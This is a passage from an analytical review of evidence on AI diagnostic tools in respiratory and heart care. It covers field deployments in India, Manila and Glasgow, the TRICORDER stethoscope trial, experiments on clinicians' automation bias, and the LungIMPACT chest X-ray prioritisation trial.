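All these children were at least five years old. Younger children cooperate less, and *Wheeze detection in real-world pediatric care* reports fewer usable recordings from pre-school children. In the Malawian hospital study, where the typical child was about a year old, Hoekstra and colleagues had no interpretable recording for five of the 100 children, even though a study physician held the stethoscope.

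### Health workers in low-resource settings

In Andhra Pradesh, India, community health workers took the Swaasa cough app from house to house between 18 February and 7 April 2026. Nammi, Sripada and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* that, after half a day of training, the workers screened 7,879 people, 42% of those eligible, with an error rate below 1%.

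All 780 people the app flagged for TB had a molecular test, and 11 had the disease, or one case for every 71 tests. Only 23 of the 780 had symptoms, and seven of those had TB. Among the other 757 there were four cases, or one for every 189 tests. The team didn't test anyone the app had cleared, so it is impossible to say whether four cases in 757 is more than testing neighbours at random would find.

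The number of referrals is the more useful result. The developer quotes a specificity of 65% for TB, which would have meant about 2,750 referrals. The actual number was less than a third of that, either because TB is easier to rule out in people at home than in people at clinics or because the team used a stricter threshold. A district that had planned its laboratory work from the developer's specificity would have greatly overestimated it.

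The follow-up for COPD worked less well. The app classed 594 people as high risk, but the health centres managed to give only 160 of them a breathing test, and 94% of those tested had an abnormal result. This is weak evidence that the app detects COPD, because nobody tested a low-risk group, many of the abnormal results showed a restrictive pattern, which is not typical of COPD, and some of the people were already being treated for lung disease.

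Of the 42 health workers who took part, 32 filled in a questionnaire on how easy the app was to use. The average scores at the two health centres were 84 and 93 out of 100, where anything above 80 counts as very good. At one centre, all 20 workers gave the top mark to every question about usefulness. Nammi and colleagues think politeness had little influence because the forms were anonymous, but answers this uniform are weak evidence about the app. The developer's field staff went along on the household visits, so it is unknown whether the workers would keep using the app on their own. Some of the paper's authors work for the developer.

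Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) studied the mobile X-ray truck in Manila on which Médecins Sans Frontières had set the software's threshold by matching the radiologists' referral rate (*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*). They held 31 interviews and three group discussions, starting about two months after the software arrived, and watched the screening for four hours. Staff said they could screen more people with less work, but they found the change of roles hard at first and needed training and technical support. People from the neighbourhood had mixed views on whether to trust a "high-tech" tool.

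The change of roles also moved some responsibility away from the radiologist. Before the software, a radiologist read every X-ray. Afterwards, the radiologist read only those that scored above the threshold, and nobody looked at the X-rays of people with a low score and no symptoms, who went straight to the exit desk.

*Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* found that health workers and clients in Nigeria considered portable X-ray machines with TB software easy to use, and that the main barriers were cost, transport and equipment problems. In a survey of national TB programmes, *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, 70% of responding countries named equipment costs or funding as a barrier to X-ray screening, as did 90% of those with the most TB.

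### The Glasgow interviews

In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed radiology staff in Glasgow before and after their hospitals began using qXR to flag X-rays that might show lung cancer. They interviewed eight radiologists, six radiographers and two administrators beforehand, and 14 of these 16 again at least five months after the software was introduced. The other two had changed jobs. They also held focus groups with eight patients, two with lung cancer and six whose X-rays had been normal.

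The software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. Under a new process introduced with it, a hospital administrator could phone the patient directly and book an urgent CT scan, a more detailed X-ray of the chest. Previously, a GP would pass on the result and ask for the scan.

Staff thought follow-up had become faster, saying that flagged patients were having scans within a few days and fewer suspicious X-rays were turning up late in the backlog. One of the patients with cancer had a scan in three or four days and started treatment within three weeks. These impressions come from staff in a randomised trial that measured the time to a scan separately.

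Before the software arrived, most staff expected many false alarms and said they preferred these to missed cancers. After months of use, few of them found the number acceptable. One radiologist said that more than nine times in ten the flagged finding was unimportant, and that checking the flags cut the week's output from about 1,500 reports to 1,400. Three radiologists who regularly read chest X-rays said the software slowed them down. It did not have access to a patient's earlier X-rays, so one of them had to line up old and new images on the screen and compare them with the software's version. The radiographers, who take the images, were happier. One said the flags encouraged her colleagues to look harder for disease.

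The radiologist who complained of lost time had also found several cancers on X-rays that the software had called normal. In Glasgow a radiologist still read every unflagged X-ray, so a patient whose cancer the software missed went back to the ordinary queue. The fear was that a reader who knew the software had found nothing might look less carefully. This over-reliance, known as automation bias, can also make readers accept a positive finding too readily. The same radiologist had seen less experienced colleagues order a CT scan because of the software's report without studying the image for long enough.

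Radiologists had worried about who would be to blame if they overruled the software and were wrong. With experience they grew comfortable overruling it and decided that their liability was much the same as before.

Some colleagues refused to use the software. The only one who agreed to an interview was an administrator who supported the aim but thought that phoning patients about an urgent scan was not her job. Some of her team thought the same. The other administrator phoned about 20 patients, and only one asked a question that needed a clinician. A radiographer guessed that about a tenth of recalled patients rang the office in a panic. The health board then reminded GPs to warn patients that a quick scan was possible, and the number of calls fell.

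The eight patients said they would prefer a few days of worry to weeks of waiting. But a clinician had phoned the two with cancer, and the other six had not needed a scan, so none had received the kind of call that worried the administrators or been through a false alarm. Patients who had a scan and turned out not to have cancer would have been better placed to answer, but some who were interested did not feel well enough to come.

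Interviews like these are good for finding problems that nobody thought to count, and sometimes the fix, as with the reminder to GPs, but they can't show how common a problem is. The accounts of 100 lost reports a week, missed cancers and hasty scan requests all came from one radiologist, who may be unusually observant or unusually sceptical. Interviews also can't settle whether the software misses too much, because a radiologist can recall the cancers that he caught and the software didn't, but not those that both missed.

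### An AI stethoscope in 96 general practices

The best evidence on whether staff keep using such a tool comes from a heart disease trial, run in the sort of practice that would also use an AI stethoscope for lungs. In *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 UK general practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and software then reports whether the patient seems to have a weak heart pump, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease.

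Over 12 months, 972 clinicians used the device in 12,725 examinations. New diagnoses of heart failure were no more common in their practices than in the other practices (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely.

After 12 months, 70% of practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or used it rarely, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings, and that one made nearly a fifth. Clinicians had to enter the results into the patient's record by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. When asked what would help most, they ranked a link to the record system above being paid to use the device. Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, an American trial in which the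 software was built into the ECG reports that doctors already received and sent alerts automatically. Nearly everyone used it, and detection rose.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol that included measures to deal with low use. It excluded practices with poor WiFi and gave each practice that received the device one training session. At six months, a steering committee was to step in if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. The final total works out at 11 a month per practice, more than twice that threshold, but one practice's heavy use can keep the average up while dozens of others don't use the device. The share of practices still using it each month would have been a better warning.

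### Why regular users seem to do better

The trial also produced a result much more favourable to the device. People examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. The British Heart Foundation and the newspapers reported these figures in August 2025. According to StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the trial had already finished by then, and only the analysis changed.

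The 0.94 is an intention-to-treat result. It compares all patients of practices that were offered the device with all patients of practices that were not, whether or not anyone used it. The practices were assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The 2.33 is a per-protocol result, which counts only people examined with the device. It compares individual patients with matched patients elsewhere, not keen practices with reluctant ones as news reports might suggest. It covers only about half of those examined, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records.

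Doctors decided whom to examine with the device, so the groups were not randomly assigned. Suppose GPs use it on 1,000 patients who seem breathless, and 30 turn out to have heart failure. Researchers match them by age, sex and medical history with 1,000 patients who saw a GP about a sore knee or a rash, and 13 of those have heart failure. The detection ratio would be 2.3 even if the device did nothing. Kelshiker and colleagues matched patients on recorded facts, which can't fully capture why a doctor became suspicious. Their controls also needed only to have had a face-to-face appointment, not necessarily a stethoscope examination.

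Some arithmetic suggests that selection accounts for much of the 2.33. If each examination was of a different person, the device reached 1.8% of the registered patients. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure across the 96 practices, or about two per 1,000 patients. If the people examined had only that average risk, about 24 would have been diagnosed anyway. Multiplying that by 2.33 adds 32 cases, a rise of about 2% across the practices, which is too small for the trial to have detected.

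The device was meant for people with symptoms, whose risk of heart failure is higher than average. If 1% of them would have been diagnosed anyway, a true ratio of 2.33 would add about 170 cases, a rise of roughly 13%, but the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval is a 2% rise. So either the examined patients were no more likely than average to have heart failure, which is hard to believe, or the true ratio was well below 2.33.

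None of this shows that the device is inaccurate. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, describes a study of 357 older patients in which an AI stethoscope picked up 12 of 13 cases of significant valve disease and an ordinary one picked up six. But trained coordinators, not GPs, operated the AI device, and several of the study's authors had worked for the manufacturer. Both studies could be right, because the device may find disease well when operated by someone whose job is to use it but change little when a busy GP has to remember to use it.

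The intention-to-treat result is the relevant one for a health service deciding whether to buy the device and train staff once. The users-only result at most justifies fixing the obstacles to use and running another trial.

### What to settle before a trial

When staff rarely use a tool, the average effect that a trial has to detect shrinks, so the trial needs more people and costs more. If staff use the tool on only half of the patients it is meant for, the average effect halves and the trial needs about four times as many people. If they use it on one patient in five, the trial needs 25 times as many. A feasibility study that estimates uptake can therefore save far more than it costs.

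| What to settle | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Usable input | Share of all eligible patients with everything the tool needs, counting failures | In Porto, parents got a full set of sounds from 60% of children |
| Time per patient | Minutes from picking up the device to entering the result in the record | GPs dropped a stethoscope that needs only a 15-second recording |
| Next step | Share of flagged people who get the confirming test | In Andhra Pradesh, 160 of 594 people at high risk of COPD had a breathing test |
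| Responsibility | A named person to act on each flag and to call the patient | Glasgow administrators disagreed about whether the calls were their job |
| Lasting use | Share of sites and staff still using the tool each month | An average of 11 recordings a month hid the practices that had stopped |

The participants should be the staff who would use the tool afterwards, including the reluctant ones, and the developer's employees should stay away once training is over. Six weeks is too short, given that use of the heart stethoscope declined over a year. Six months would be a reasonable minimum, and the thresholds for going ahead should be written down beforehand.

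The feasibility study is also the time to test ways to increase use. In the stethoscope trial, the committee was to consider repeat training and a link to the record system as fallbacks once the trial was under way. Testing them in a few practices first would have shown whether they raised use, and the trial could then have started with the version that worked.

In *Decoding breath*, Oganesova, Wanat and colleagues plan to interview up to 20 primary care clinicians about Eupnoos before anyone adopts it. Eupnoos is a phone app that listens to a forced breath for signs of narrowed airways. The interviews may reveal obvious conflicts with how clinics work. But most of the Glasgow staff who said in advance that they could accept false alarms later changed their minds, so the clinicians' answers will need checking again once they have used the app on their own patients.

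## Experiments on how AI advice changes clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can use a tool every day without changing their decisions, or its advice can lead them to make mistakes they would not have made alone. Researchers test for both by giving clinicians old cases with known answers and comparing their decisions with and without the tool's advice.

In some experiments, every clinician reads cases both with and without AI advice. Because each clinician is compared with themselves, a small group can give a fairly precise answer, but practice or tiredness may affect the later readings. Other experiments randomise clinicians to advice or no advice. These need more people because clinicians differ a lot in skill.

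If a tool errs on one case in 20, a clinician in a 20-case test would see only about one error, which is too few to study. Many researchers therefore add extra wrong advice, and some make up all the advice.

### Why the pair must be tested together

Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases and a tool in 80%. It is tempting to assume that the clinician will score at least 80% with the tool's help. For a yes-or-no question, the actual score is:

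accuracy with the tool = accuracy alone + (share of cases only the tool gets right × how often the clinician switches to its answer) − (share of cases only the clinician gets right × how often the clinician switches to its answer)

If the tool and the clinician make unrelated errors, only the tool is right in 24 of every 100 cases, and only the clinician is right in 14. A clinician who always followed the tool when it was right and never when it was wrong would score 94%, and one who did the opposite would score 56%. A clinician who accepted half of the useful corrections and a quarter of the harmful ones would score 78.5%, better than the clinician alone (70%) but worse than the tool alone (80%). One who accepted a quarter of the useful corrections and half of the harmful ones would score 69%, slightly worse than having no tool.

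Testing the tool and the clinician separately can't show how often clinicians change their decisions after seeing the tool's advice. Their accuracy figures also don't show how much their errors overlap. If the tool fails on the same hard cases as the clinician, it can correct fewer of the clinician's mistakes.

### The respiratory failure experiment

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply the body with enough oxygen or clear its carbon dioxide. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or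 COPD had caused the respiratory failure.

Each clinician first reviewed two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy, and then six with a model's predictions. Three of these six cases used a standard model, and three used a systematically biased one that repeatedly made the same kind of error. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw an image explaining each prediction by showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced it.

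| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased advice did about four times as much harm as standard advice did good. If those effects stayed the same for any mix of biased and standard advice, a tool without explanations would do more harm than good once its advice was biased in more than about one case in five. This is only a rough guide, because clinicians might react differently as the mix changes.

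The biased model's explanations highlighted areas of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, and Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice. The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible but the experiment did not establish one. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have, which lowered specificity.

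### Hiding the wrong advice

A developer might have the tool withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine states. Each clinician read nine cases of respiratory failure and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) or steroids. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions.

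The main results cover only the diagnoses for which the model's prediction was wrong or the filter had marked it as doubtful:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatments withheld when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the advice stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. All the clinicians in that group had ticked a box confirming that a lack of advice did not mean the patient was free of the disease, but many still seem to have assumed it did. The test also made hiding advice easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and a real tool can't identify its wrong predictions with certainty.

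A screening tool that returns "no result" could have the same effect, so an experiment should include some blank results. Not every tool leaves a blank. When a breathing test is not good enough, the program in the British spirometry trial adds a warning but still shows its interpretation, so clinicians may see a wrong answer.

Wrong advice reduced accuracy more among clinicians with less training. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 for physicians. It fell by 9 points for clinicians who had used a decision tool before and by 12 for the rest. Hiding the advice fully restored the experienced users' accuracy but recovered only 3 points for the others. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. The larger drop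 among less-trained clinicians is still a concern because front-line screening often relies on staff with less medical training than anyone in this experiment.

### Fifty spirometry records

The SPIRO-AID trial tested AI advice on its intended users, British GPs, nurses and other primary care clinicians who refer patients for spirometry or interpret the results. It randomised them to read 50 records with or without a report from the AI software ArtiQ.Spiro. Doe and colleagues drew the records at random from 1,122 patients seen in the London borough of Hillingdon, fixing the proportions so that 40% had COPD, 20% had normal lungs, and the rest had asthma or other diseases. Specialists decided the correct diagnoses using the patients' full medical notes, without seeing the software's reports.

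Clinicians with the software named the correct diagnosis in 58.7% of records, and those without it in 49.7%. Alobaidi reports a gain of 15.9 points on the COPD records. Since those were 20 of the 50 records, the gain on the other 30 must have been only about 4 points. If one patient in five had COPD, and the gains for COPD and non-COPD patients stayed the same, the overall gain would fall from 9 points to about 7.

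The software also reduced the variation in clinicians' scores, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points compared with 16.6 without it. This is consistent with weaker readers gaining most, but the strongest readers may also have gained little or even lost accuracy.

Only 133 of the 234 clinicians finished all 50 records. Almost equal numbers finished in the two groups (66 and 67), so the software probably didn't make people drop out, but those who finished may have been more interested in spirometry than most of their colleagues. The records also probably came from the same collection that Sunjaya and colleagues had used to measure the software's accuracy, so the trial doesn't show how well the advice would work on patients elsewhere.

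Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals' *Study shows AI helps clinicians diagnose lung conditions more accurately* (2025) reports that the software alone was more accurate than clinicians using it, so the clinicians must have rejected some good advice. In an earlier study of 62 lung specialists, which Alobaidi describes, however, specialists with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 74.6% with that help. Specialists probably know enough to spot many of the software's mistakes, while GPs who interpret few breathing tests are less able to. The specialists' version also showed how much each measurement had contributed to the result, which may have helped them.

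Clinicians in the trial had only limited information about each patient, whereas a GP can ask about smoking, look at old records or repeat the test. An experiment that included those steps might show that GPs improve on the software alone, so the trial does not settle whether primary care should let the software decide.

### Chest X-rays in the emergency department

In April 2026, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca tested 231 Turkish emergency doctors on 20 chest X-rays (*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*). Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The doctors first read each X-ray alone, then saw it again with the AI software's result and said whether they would order a CT scan.

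On X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, doctors wrongly answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the software correctly marked the problem, doctors changed 211 of those answers to an order for a CT scan. In the other 128 cases, more than a third, they still did not order one.

The study's other main figures are less reliable. Orders for CT scans seemed to rise from 8.1% to 26.7%, but doctors who first answered "yes, pneumothorax" were counted as not wanting a scan, because the first question did not let them give both answers. Orders also rose on healthy X-rays, from 7.1% to 12.8%, although the software had correctly marked nothing on them. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. When these were excluded, orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7% overall and did not rise on healthy X-rays. Some of the 211 changes of mind may also be among the contradictory answers.

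Cırıl and colleagues report that the share of subtle cases caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. They counted a case as caught if the doctor spotted it alone or ordered a scan after the software's alert, so the share could not fall. The result also covers only correct advice, because the researchers excluded every X-ray that the software had misclassified.

### Agreement and usability in Thailand

Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, asked five chest radiologists to use a Thai X-ray program for more than two months and rate it. The radiologists gave it 89 out of 100 for usability. The program's readings were "concordant" with the radiologists' on 93.6% of 19,871 X-rays.

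That figure depends on a loose definition of agreement. It includes 856 X-rays on which the program found something but missed other findings that the radiologist added, and 2,003 on which the program and radiologist agreed only in part. They agreed completely on 15,737, or 79%. The researchers also treated five kinds of finding, including nodules, masses and fluid in the lungs, as one category, so calling a nodule a mass would still count as agreement.

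The X-rays came from the hospital that had supplied the program's training data. The program's average sensitivity was 82.2% at 13 other Thai hospitals, compared with 92.4% at that hospital. Three of the six researchers work for the company that makes the program. The five specialists in the study liked the program and usually agreed with it, but the study did not compare them with radiologists working unaided, so it does not show whether the program improved their decisions. The specialists were also not front-line staff, who would be less likely to notice what the program had missed.

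### Advice from language models

A language model can give its reasons in words, which a clinician can check more easily than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists to read 20 CT and MRI cases from various parts of the body. One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

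| Form of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain for radiologists (points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0, may be chance | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5, may be chance | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

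Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. Much of the gain may instead come from doctors accepting correct advice more readily. Part of it also comes from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, but the advantage over the other two formats remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

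The ranked list misled radiologists most easily, even though it resembles the way doctors weigh alternatives. It also gave them the most wrong first answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would make fewer errors. But doctors might trust a more accurate model more and so miss a larger share of its remaining errors. The experiment would need repeating with a current model and with respiratory cases read by front-line staff.

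### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias, the over-reliance that a Glasgow radiologist had seen in colleagues, can cause both unnecessary tests and missed disease. In the clearest experiment on mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

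When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. The suggestions did not come from a real AI program, so the drop measures how much radiologists trust advice they believe comes from AI, and such trust can mislead them with a tool of any quality.

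*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes similar results from chest X-ray experiments, in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The source of the advice may matter less than its content. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This suggests that a colleague's mistaken opinion would mislead a front-line nurse about as much as a program's, but a program can repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

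The opposite error is sticking to a wrong answer when the tool is right, which the Turkish doctors did 128 times. A primary care experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured both errors with ratios that exceed 1 when the error outweighs the corresponding correct response.

| Clinical experience | Misled by wrong advice | Stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice |
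|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Here, experienced doctors were better both at resisting wrong advice and at accepting right advice. They seem to have been better at judging the advice, so training need not reduce one error by increasing the other, and teaching staff merely to be sceptical of AI would be the wrong aim.

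### Who reads first

The timing of the software's marks may also matter. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that a radiologist who reads an X-ray before seeing the marks can complete a normal search, but marks that appear from the start may change where the radiologist looks. A reader who goes straight to the marked spot could overlook a problem elsewhere.

The Turkish experiment made doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result. So did *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), which tested six intensive care doctors. This order lets researchers see every change of mind, but it also gives each doctor a second look at the image. Some would have corrected themselves without AI, so the software's benefit may look larger than it is. A fair comparison would give a control group a second look without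 the software's result.

Hospitals may not use the tools in that order. The Turkish program normally shows its marks as soon as the X-ray reaches the screen. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, radiologists paste a report written by a language model into their own system and then edit it. None of the respiratory experiments above randomised clinicians to see the advice first or last, so they can't show how much the order matters. Researchers should test the order the clinic will use, or both orders if the clinic has not decided.

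Experiments should also measure clinicians' confidence, because a confident clinician is less likely to repeat a test or ask a colleague. In SPIRO-AID, clinicians with the software were more accurate and rated themselves more confident, which would be a problem if their confidence rose equally on the records they got wrong. In the 2025 respiratory failure experiment, hiding doubtful advice slightly raised clinicians' average rating of case difficulty, from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, but they still undertreated.

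### False alarms and vigilance fatigue

Most experiments contain far more disease than a clinic sees, which changes what the advice is worth. Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity:

| | Experiment, half the patients ill | Clinic, 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who are ill | 3 in 4 | About 1 in 34 |
| Cleared patients who are ill | 1 in 8 | About 1 in 690 |

Following the flag is a good habit in the experiment, but a nurse in the clinic who follows up every flag will be wrong 33 times out of 34. After a few weeks, the nurse may stop taking any flags seriously, including the correct ones. The Glasgow radiologist who judged more than nine in ten flags unimportant was working in conditions much closer to those in the second column.

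Clinicians may also miss illness in patients the AI has cleared, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens (vigilance fatigue). A nurse who has seen hundreds of correct all-clears in a row has little reason to examine the next patient as carefully. An experiment with 20 cases can't detect this decline in attention, and one that gives wrong advice in a third of cases may even keep people unusually alert.

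Rejecting many flags can be sensible. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026), software marked 173 nodules on X-rays where a senior radiologist counted 92, so at least 81 of its marks were wrong by that standard. Two young radiologists reported 52 and 54 nodules working alone, and 66 and 65 with the software's help. They evidently dismissed most of the extra marks, but still reported fewer nodules than the senior radiologist, so they probably dismissed some real ones too.

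### How the experiments distort the effect

| Feature of the experiment | Likely effect on the apparent benefit | Likely effect on the apparent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Far more disease than in a clinic | Larger, because there are more misses to correct and most flags are right | Smaller, because there are fewer false alarms |
| Only correct advice | Larger | Hidden completely |
| Wrong advice in a third or half of cases | Smaller overall | Larger overall, but perhaps smaller for each error if readers become wary |
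| A few minutes or weeks of use | Larger if false alarms would wear down trust, smaller if staff would learn the tool's weaknesses | Smaller if attention fades with time |
| No patient at stake | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is hard to settle because treating real patients changes several conditions at once. Clinicians in the 2025 respiratory failure experiment had about two minutes per case and received a $50 gift card for taking part. They may have accepted advice that they would have checked before treating a real person, so the experiment may overstate automation bias. In a real clinic, a second clinician or a later test might also catch a mistake. But clinic staff are busier and interrupted more often, and Cırıl and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Doctors who overrule a flag may also fear blame if the patient turns out to be ill.

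Experiments and studies in live care therefore have to complement each other. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tools for the condition that both Jabbour experiments used, and described the tools' real-world clinical impact as unclear. A trial on real patients can measure that impact, but researchers can't ethically plant wrong advice in it, so they have to wait for the tool's own errors, which may be too few to show how staff respond.

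## Randomised trials of chest X-ray AI in routine care

LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of its kind, tested whether patients in English hospitals get a CT scan and a lung cancer diagnosis sooner when AI software moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. In results released in March 2026, X-ray reports came about 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis measurably sooner.

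### How LungIMPACT worked

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of adults whose GPs had sent them for a chest X-ray at one of five NHS trusts in England. From July 2023 to December 2024, the same version of qXR, the program that Glasgow also used, read every X-ray.

The trial randomised weekdays at each site to have AI prioritisation on or off. When it was on, the program sent an alert to the reporting worklist for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it at once. The person writing the report could see the program's marks on the image on all days, so the trial compared receiving AI results early with receiving them later.

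Randomising days spread differences in staffing evenly between the two arms. It also meant the researchers did not need each patient's consent. Patients could opt out, but only one did. The researchers planned to include eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023). Three trusts dropped out, mainly for logistical reasons, and they extended recruitment by eight months. They analysed 93,326 X-rays, and 558 patients had lung cancer, slightly more than the 530 needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 10-day reduction in time to diagnosis.

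| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off (47,339 X-rays) | Prioritisation on (45,987 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

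Only the first row shows a difference larger than chance would easily produce. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about eight days sooner to seven days later, so the trial rules out a large gain but not a gain of a few days. The evidence against a large gain is stronger for CT scans, where the interval extends only to a 7% shorter wait.

An earlier report on the same trial was much more favourable to the software. In late 2024, before recruitment had finished, the trial's lead researcher told a radiology conference that patients had a CT scan after 27 days with prioritisation and 32 days without, a difference he described as significant. Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported these figures, which came from 2,750 scans. The final analysis, of 13,347 scans, did not show this gap. Many patients in the early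 analysis had not yet had the later scans that would lengthen the median, so the two results measure different things. The trial's plan had not provided for an interim analysis.

### Why the faster reports did not help patients

Moving an X-ray up a queue can save at most the time it would otherwise have waited there. In these hospitals that wait was typically two days, while diagnosis took about six weeks. If all 13 hours saved had carried through to diagnosis, the median time to diagnosis would have fallen by about half a day, while the researchers were looking for a ten-day reduction.

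The other steps took much longer. Among patients with lung cancer whose X-rays looked abnormal to both the software and the radiologist, the median time was eight days to a CT scan and 38 days to diagnosis. The difference between these medians isn't an exact measure of the time from scan to diagnosis, but most of the wait evidently came after the scan. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. The steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic appointment and the meeting where specialists agree on a diagnosis.

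The trial did not change any of those steps. England's national guidance says that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. The patients had only 172 same-day scans (88 on days with prioritisation and 84 on days without) and 477 scans within 72 hours. On days with prioritisation, there was about one same-day scan for every 520 X-rays. Hospitals had too few scanners and staff to do more. Across England in April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days.

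The alerts may also have been too common to give any X-ray much priority. By the published counts, the program marked an opacity, a pale patch on the lung, on at least 19,215 X-rays, about a fifth of the total. That figure excludes X-rays on which the program and the report fully agreed, and alerts for the other 28 findings. Even on days when X-rays were prioritised, only a quarter of reports were ready within seven hours, by which time most patients would have left the building.

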